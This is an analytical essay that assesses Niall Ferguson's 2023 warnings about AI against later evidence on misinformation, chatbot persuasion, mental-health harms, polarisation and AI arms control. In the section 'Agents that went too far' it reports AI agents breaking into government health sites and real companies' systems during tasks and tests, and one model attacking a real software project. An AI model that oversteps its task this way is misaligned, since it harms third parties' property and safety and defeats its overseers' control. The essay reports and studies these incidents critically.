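Other counts also found that AI accounted for a small share of election misinformation. The News Literacy Project, an American educational nonprofit, collected about a thousand examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found generative AI in roughly 6 per cent. Meta reported that AI material made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. All these counts omit fakes that nobody noticed or that people shared privately, and they are most likely to miss AI-written text, which is what GPT-4 produced. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than twenty operations that tried to misuse its models that year, but had seen no sign that AI helped them build viral audiences.

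On this evidence, there was no flood of fakes, at least not of detectable ones. Cochrane's argument held up better than Ferguson's because people who wanted to mislead voters already had cheap ways to do it and had never been limited by a shortage of fake videos.

Later experiments give some support to Ferguson's broader worry that LLMs "manipulate us". Two months before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, as described in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. The chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

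Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and the right instructions increased it by as much as 27 per cent. The most effective technique was to pack the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

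These chatbots changed minds by arguing, and people knew they were talking to a machine, so the effect did not depend on the convincing imitation of humans that alarmed Ferguson. The experiments also provided the chatbots with an audience, whereas a campaign would first have to get an opponent's supporters to talk politics with its chatbot, which is much harder than showing them an advertisement.

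### Chatbots and breakdown

Ferguson's only evidence that AI could drive people "individually insane" was one man's death. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a married father of two in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He was already extremely anxious about climate change. According to the paper, the chatbot did not challenge his despair, and some of its messages encouraged his suicidal thoughts. His widow believed he would still be alive if not for the chatbot.

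She may be right, but one case cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. It is also odd evidence about GPT-4 and its successors, because the chatbot ran on GPT-J, a far smaller and weaker model. If the chatbot contributed to his death, it did so as an agreeable companion that was always available to a desperate man, and it did not need to be more intelligent than he was.

Families in the United States have since taken similar cases to court. Megan Garcia sued the companion service Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement does not establish what caused Sewell's death. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility.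 The lawsuits made long records of troubling conversations public.

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimates that in a given week 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to some 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These alarming numbers are mainly evidence that very many people in crisis talk to a chatbot, since any group of 800 million includes many who are psychotic or suicidal. To show that ChatGPT made things worse, OpenAI would have to compare its users with similar people who did not use it.

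Clinical research is also limited. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots. The records also cannot show whether the chatbot worsened the illness or the illness led the patient to use the chatbot.

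Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so the link with loneliness may exist because lonely people talk longer.

There is also evidence that chatbots can help. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, much more than among those on a waiting list. Therabot's developers had trained it for therapy and clinicians monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence about Eliza. But it does suggest that the harm depends on how a company designs its chatbot and is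 not inherent in machines that talk like people.

Ferguson noticed a real danger early and on little evidence. But he wrote that AI would drive "us" insane, whereas the people known to have come to harm are a small minority of users, many of whom were already vulnerable.

### Collective madness

His larger forecast, that LLMs would drive people "collectively into civil war", cannot be clearly tested because he gave no date or measure for it. The United States has not had a civil war since the column appeared, but he could reply that it has not happened yet. If one did begin, it would be very hard to separate the effect of LLMs from the effects of social media and of political divisions that predate both.

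The closest thing to a test of Ferguson's forecast is whether LLMs push people's opinions apart. In *Pro-social media*, the writer Dylan Matthews distinguishes technologies that make people's views more alike from those that make them diverge. He puts the printing press and social media in the second group, the press because it let readers compare texts and notice contradictions. In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch reported in the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the main chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Ferguson cited this finding that June, although it runs against his own forecast.

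James Rosen-Birch, who attacked Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026), explains that the users in the experiment were themselves LLMs. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them political views taken from survey data. The users discussed politics with the chatbots, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's reply.

This formula makes some convergence almost inevitable. Suppose two users are at 0 and 10 on a political scale, and the chatbot gives both an answer at 5. The formula moves them to 1 and 9. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the gap always shrinks by a fifth, whatever the chatbot's politics. If it agreed with each user, they would stay at 0 and 10. The experiment can therefore show whether chatbots give similar answers to people who disagree, but the size of the change in users' opinions is an assumption.

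Burn-Murdoch justified the 20 per cent figure by citing Hackenburg's study. Rosen-Birch objects that Hackenburg's team measured how real people responded to models instructed to persuade them, and found no general shift of a fifth towards a chatbot's own views. He also points out that chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, which would weaken the convergence. William Brady and Finkel, who have spent years studying polarisation, reject the hopeful conclusion altogether in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

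Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts Burn-Murdoch's finding with reports of "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot. Both could be true, since chatbots might draw most people slightly towards the centre while contributing to delusions in a few. That would be bad for those few and their families, but very different from the widespread madness in Raskolnikov's nightmare.

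### Agents that went too far

No AI has tried to exterminate humanity over climate change. But in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) did several things nobody had asked them to do. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare system and three other government health websites. Bryant writes that they had been given the routine task of collecting medical and health data.

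Anthropic described four other break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had been told during security tests that they were in a simulation, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

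People gave the agents in these incidents a task, and the agents disregarded other people's property or safety while pursuing it. This is much closer to the climate example in *Doom*, which began with an order, than to the column's scenario, in which a model turns against people because of what it has read.

Ignorance was not the only problem. The UK AI Security Institute replayed another incident from 2026, in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reported that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

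There is some evidence for Ferguson's underlying idea that a model's training text might turn it against people, though it concerns a different kind of text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch on text that differed in how much it said about AI and how AI behaves. They then asked the models what they would do in a range of scenarios. Models trained on more text about AI systems behaving badly chose the harmful action more often. Extra text about AI behaving well cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these differences but did not remove them.

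This makes sense if a model learns from descriptions of AI how something like itself behaves. Unlike a report on carbon emissions, a story about an AI that wipes out humanity to save the climate describes such behavior. If the result holds for much larger models, Ferguson's column was therefore riskier for GPT-5 to train on than the climate science he worried about. One column among trillions of words would make no measurable difference, though, and choosing an answer in a made-up scenario is very different from breaking into a computer system.

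## Ferguson's writing on AI after the column

Ferguson recommended no policy in the column, but by June 2026 he wanted the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI, as the Cold War superpowers had negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. The idea came from Kissinger, who spent part of his last year promoting it.

### Kissinger's last campaign

Kissinger was 99 when the column appeared, and he talked about AI so often that Fortune (2023) suggested his warnings might be among the last parts of his legacy. He called for AI arms control on his last foreign trip, to Beijing that July, and again in October with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether AI would let a few people make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, and whether it could erode nuclear deterrence. They expected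 a pause or ban to fail, as the most ambitious nuclear proposals had, because states would not give up that much sovereignty. But they thought Washington and Beijing could learn from the narrower agreements that Washington and Moscow reached later. Ferguson's column makes the earlier part of this argument but does not suggest learning from those agreements.

Kissinger died in November 2023. Ferguson wrote the foreword to Kissinger's last book, *Genesis* (2024), written with Schmidt and Mundie. The publisher's description lists climate change first among the crises that AI will help people address, whereas Ferguson had imagined in the column an AI that would address it by killing everyone.

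### Harari and "pseudo-intelligence"

Ferguson had taken Yudkowsky seriously, but he was scathing about Harari in *The Doom Nexus* (2025), a review of Harari's book *Nexus*. He called Harari "a prophet of doom for the Internet Age" and attributed his alarm about AI to "shallow scholarship". He thought Harari's books sold so well because of "the doom-mongering, not the history".

Harari had signed the pause letter. Two weeks before Ferguson's column, he and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that people had "summoned an alien intelligence". They worried mainly about what a machine that had mastered language would do to politics and culture, and Ferguson's column ends with the same worry. His review does not contradict the column, since he could share Harari's worry and still find his history poor. But Ferguson's complaint about doom-mongering also applies to him, since he had published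 a book called *Doom* and opened the column with a forecast of everyone's death.

Later in 2025, Ferguson wrote about students in *AI's great brain robbery*. He borrowed the term "pseudo-intelligence" from Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age* and described the "catastrophic effect" it was having on actual intelligence. This was his second new name for AI, after "inhuman intelligence", and it suggests a fake rather than something strange and powerful. The novel is awkward support for his fear, because its version of a chatbot is an interactive book that gives a poor girl an excellent education.

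### Two races

Ferguson's fullest treatment of AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, his Hoover working paper of 2 June 2026. He thought AI needed a book like Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), and he modelled the paper's title on it. Kissinger had argued that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because carrying it out would be so catastrophic.

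He describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies, or perhaps only two. He compares the companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, who fight over the new market in narcotics. In his view, regulators have as little hope of controlling these companies as the FBI had of controlling organised crime in the 1950s and 1960s.

The paper contains good reasons to doubt this. In the 1890s Underwriters Laboratories, a private body, made its safety certificates close to a legal requirement by getting insurers and building codes to require them. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute. Prosecutors did eventually break up the mafia's ruling commission. Ferguson also writes that Washington had consciously decided not to regulate AI, and that its AI standards centre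 had a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory might pay one senior researcher. By this account the government had chosen not to act, though the mafia comparison makes it look unable to.

Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans, and almost 80 per cent of Trump voters, said AI needed regulation. Three years after predicting that LLMs would push people towards civil war, he describes hostility to AI as one of the few things that unite the two parties.

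### People as horses

Ferguson borrowed a comparison with horses from the historian Matthew Lowenstein to explain what AI might do to people economically. He observed that the number of horses collapsed when engines replaced them, rather than the horses becoming unemployed. Britain had about 1.3 million horses in 1811 and 3.3 million in 1911, but by 1965 British farms used only 21,000. American farms had roughly 20 million horses at their peak, between 1910 and 1920, and 1.6 million in 1974.

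His figures mix counts of farm horses with counts of all horses. He gives the British decline as 98 per cent, but a fall from 3.3 million to 21,000 would be more than 99 per cent, so he is probably using an earlier count of farm horses that he does not state. He also says that the United States still has about 7 million horses, kept mostly for pleasure. That is about two-thirds fewer than the 20 million once on farms, while the 92 per cent decline he gives is for farm horses alone.

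Lowenstein's argument still holds after these corrections. Horses flourished while people needed them, and afterwards depended on people's affection. A superintelligence that valued people might look after them in the same way, but nobody knows how to make it value them. It could find more profitable uses for the land and energy people consume, which is Yudkowsky's point about atoms in economic terms.

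Economists usually reply that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argues that people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a person and an AI working together do even slightly better than the AI alone. Ferguson answers that Krier does not say how long this will last. Another problem with Krier's argument is that having useful work does not guarantee a living. A horse in 1950 could still pull a plough, but its work was often worth less than the cost of keeping it.

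Unlike horses, people own property, vote, and decide for themselves how many children to have. If AI took most of their jobs, they could still tax its owners. They would end up like the horses only if they also lost political control, and Ferguson's evidence about employment is not enough to support that claim. His suggestion that birth rates are falling because people sense their own obsolescence is even weaker, since fertility in most rich countries fell below replacement level decades before ChatGPT.

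Ferguson is more convincing when he writes about his own work. In the column, he said that no existing AI could write a better biography of Kissinger than he could. By 2026, he found that Google's Gemini could write sophisticated, well-researched historical articles very quickly, with only occasional fabrications. He also found that one company's prediction engine seemed to match the best human forecasters, and forecasting is part of what his advisory firm sells. He now thought it quite plausible that he was "essentially a mid-twentieth-century horse".

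### Mythos and Taiwan

Ferguson considered war a greater danger than unemployment, and his main evidence was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. It also combined several flaws in the core of Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Anthropic gave the model to more than 50 large organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find their own flaws first. Ferguson thought Anthropic was threatening its rivals by demonstrating its weapon to the biggest users of AI, rather than acting altruistically.

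He worried more about how Beijing saw it. Naveen Krishnan, whom he quotes, had argued that models like Mythos favour attackers, who need only one flaw, while defenders must find and patch them all. Ferguson accepted that the advantage might return to defenders over time, but he expected attackers to benefit first, and he asked whether Mythos was a "cybernuke". That word seems too strong, since attackers have so far exploited only a small share of the flaws on record.

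He compared the months in which America had Mythos and China did not to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb. Xi Jinping might reasonably fear that the United States would use its lead to launch a cyberattack, and might decide to act first. The obvious target was Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Following the strategist Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggested that China could, without invading, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the Americans to resist. The Americans were badly placed to do so because they had run down their munitions in that year's war with Iran. Ferguson thought such a crisis was much closer than most experts assumed.

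This is the reasoning of *The Dark Forest*, and it fits two nuclear powers much better than it did GPT-4. Both governments want to survive, neither can be sure of the other's intentions, and a sudden advance could put either ahead.

The argument is weak in its choice of target, because seizing TSMC would not deprive the Americans of Mythos or of the chips already in their data centres. China would provoke the attack it feared while still being vulnerable to it. China would also need the Dutch company ASML to keep servicing the chipmaking machines, although Ferguson doubted that the Dutch would enforce American sanctions.

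### From the Baruch Plan to détente

Ferguson proposed a remedy for each race. He argued that the companies should make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals, lunatics and adversaries were certain to use them. He wrote that LLMs "are not a consumer product". He also argued that the United States and China should negotiate to ease their rivalry, as in the détente that followed the worst years of the Cold War, and use their joint dominance of advanced AI to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos.

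The agreement among companies would keep the best models away from ordinary criminals for a while. It would not have stopped the break-ins that agents carried out during companies' own tests in 2026, and it would not cover Chinese models that anyone can download. It could also be illegal for competitors to agree to withhold their products. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies that September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down already amounted to an unlawful agreement. The companies would probably need help from the government, which Ferguson had just described as not wanting to regulate them.

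His proposal for the superpowers is compatible with his 2023 argument that the failure of the Baruch Plan showed a moratorium was hopeless, although he now draws a different lesson from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan would have required every country to give up the bomb, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five powers to keep it. But he had also treated six months as far too short for any international framework in the column, and Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. If an AI treaty took years to negotiate, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, the models it was meant to contain would already have spread.

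Ferguson's reason for expecting China to agree is also doubtful. He writes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up with the United States, but that China should want talks now because it is behind and vulnerable. Yet the Soviet Union was further behind in 1946, when it had no bomb, and it rejected the Baruch Plan. If 2026 resembles the years of the American monopoly, as Ferguson says, that precedent suggests China may refuse too.

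Ferguson concluded that, unless both races slowed down, humanity was in grave danger from "an alien intelligence that did not have to invade Earth, because we created it". He linked the sentence to his 2023 column. The ending is odd because people do most of the damage in the rest of the paper. Criminals design viruses, commanders sacrifice their troops as chess programs sacrifice pieces, and a frightened Chinese leader starts a war.

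The historian Adam Tooze objects to this kind of analogy altogether. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) does not name Ferguson, but it lists the nuclear arms race and a second Cold War among the comparisons that he thinks mislead people by comforting them. They are comforting because everyone knows that the superpowers managed the arms race and that the West won. Tooze denies that AI is a rerun of the Manhattan Project, mainly because of how it is financed. He writes that today's dangerous technology runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". Stopping the AI boom might therefore crash the stock market, he argues, which cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have done.

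Tooze's charge of false comfort partly fits Ferguson, whose story runs from the Cuban missile crisis to the treaties of the 1970s and so suggests that the world will avoid disaster. He did address the financial risk, repeating a calculation that $9 trillion of investment would need to earn about $900 billion a year in profit, and therefore $2.7 trillion in revenue, and warning that a crash could cause a recession. But he mistakenly left this risk out of his case for arms control. If investors have paid for ever better models, a government that restricts those models could cause a crash. Ferguson saw this problem in 2023, when he listed the billions invested in AI and wished good luck to anyone trying to turn it all off.

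### Holocaust denial and science fiction

Ferguson returned to the subject of manipulation in July 2026, this time writing as a historian of the Jews and the world wars. In *The Death of History*, he and John-Clark Levin argued that algorithms and AI had brought Holocaust denial into the mainstream, and that historians "must admit a bitter defeat" (Ferguson and Levin, 2026). Levin, a former Harvard student, works on forecasts of superintelligence and advises Ferguson's firm on AI.

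The people they blame by name, such as the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes, reached their audiences mainly through video and social media, which is a case against recommendation algorithms more than against LLMs. A month earlier, Ferguson himself had cited Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots draw opinions together. Experiments also suggest that chatbots can do some of the debunking. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that when people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

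In August, Ferguson (2026) linked to the 2023 column again in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* and repeated his claim that nobody can understand AI's potential effects without reading science fiction. He was answering Musk, who had told *The Economist* that AI and robots would produce more than people could consume, making work as optional as growing vegetables. Musk took this future from the *Culture* novels by the Scottish author Iain M. Banks, in which benevolent superintelligent "Minds" govern people who never need to work.

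Ferguson thought Banks's two main assumptions about AI, limitless abundance and machines that share human priorities, were both very unlikely. He spent much of the column on Banks's politics and the sarcasm of his characters, which have no bearing on either assumption. But he also wrote that no earlier invention, from fire to the internet, had the potential to replace humans altogether. This view is close to Tooze's, and it limits how much anyone can learn about AI from nuclear treaties or horses.

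### Asking chatbots about doom

In September, Ferguson asked five chatbots for their p(doom), which he defined as the probability that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. He printed the answers in *AIpocalypse Now*.

| Chatbot | Its own estimate | Range it reported from researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | About 2% | None |
| Kimi | Roughly 1–5% | None |
| Claude | Well under 5% | Near zero to well above 10% |
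| ChatGPT | About 10% | None |
| Gemini | Declined to give one | Near zero to above 50% |

From these answers, Ferguson concluded that "even the models themselves admit" a probability ranging from below 10 per cent to above 50 per cent. But all four chatbots that gave an estimate put it at 10 per cent or less, and the figure above 50 came from Gemini's summary of researchers' views.

The answers would be poor evidence even if he had reported them correctly. A chatbot generates its number as it does any other text, and may give a different one if asked the same question again. The word "admit" suggests that it has private knowledge of its own plans. Ferguson added that the models have an incentive to understate the danger. Their developers may well train them to sound reassuring, but that is a reason to disregard their estimates rather than adjust them upward.

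Ferguson did not need to exaggerate. Even a risk of 2 per cent, the lowest single figure, would be intolerable, with some 160 million expected deaths. Strangely, he told readers in the same article that they could disregard Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the risk above 10 per cent. Ferguson joked that the company used to raise money with such talk.

He asked them to look instead at what the models had done in recent months, which is much better advice. But he also called the companies' sudden wish to slow down a "nonrational decision" and saw the near-universal agreement as a bad sign. In June he had said humanity was in grave danger unless the race slowed down.

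### AI empires

Ferguson's next major essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 20 October 2026. He wrote it with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *The Age of AI* and was an early investor in Anthropic. In the column, Ferguson had discounted AI's defenders because they were heavily invested in it.

The three authors argue that China and the United States have built a new kind of empire, which rules over knowledge as well as territory. They compare AI to the silver of Habsburg Spain and the oil of the American century, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). This treats AI as a raw material rather than as the alien intelligence of the 2023 column. The comparison explains well why other countries depend on the two powers, but it leaves out the risk that AI, unlike silver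 or oil, might disobey its owners.

Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation, gives their reasoning in more detail. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, so countries did not have to compete for scarce materials to make it. The most advanced AI requires chips, energy and enormous capital. A few companies in two countries control it, while Congo and Indonesia supply minerals and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label data for a few dollars an hour. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power but lacks the best chips.

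The authors think the contest may be decided by who can afford it, rather than by who first builds an AI that matches people at everything. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its existing fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. The arms race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. They derive a trilemma from such cases, in which a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three. They point out that the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

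The commentator Andrew Watt thought this confused money with real resources. Electricity and engineers can run short, but Watt argues that debt in a country's own currency is not a crushing burden on the government that issues it. His point is reasonable and weakens the comparison with Britain after 1945, which had to borrow heavily in dollars. The United States can still face inflation or higher interest rates if it borrows too much, so the trilemma may describe a real pressure, but a gap of $7 billion between two budgets of nearly $900 billion is a poor measure of that pressure.

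The authors also warn that Taiwan's chips could still cause a war, and again propose arms control. They would restrict models that exceed agreed limits in areas such as cyberattack and biological design, and set conditions for releasing them. They concede that monitoring would be difficult. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't detect someone copying a trained model's files.
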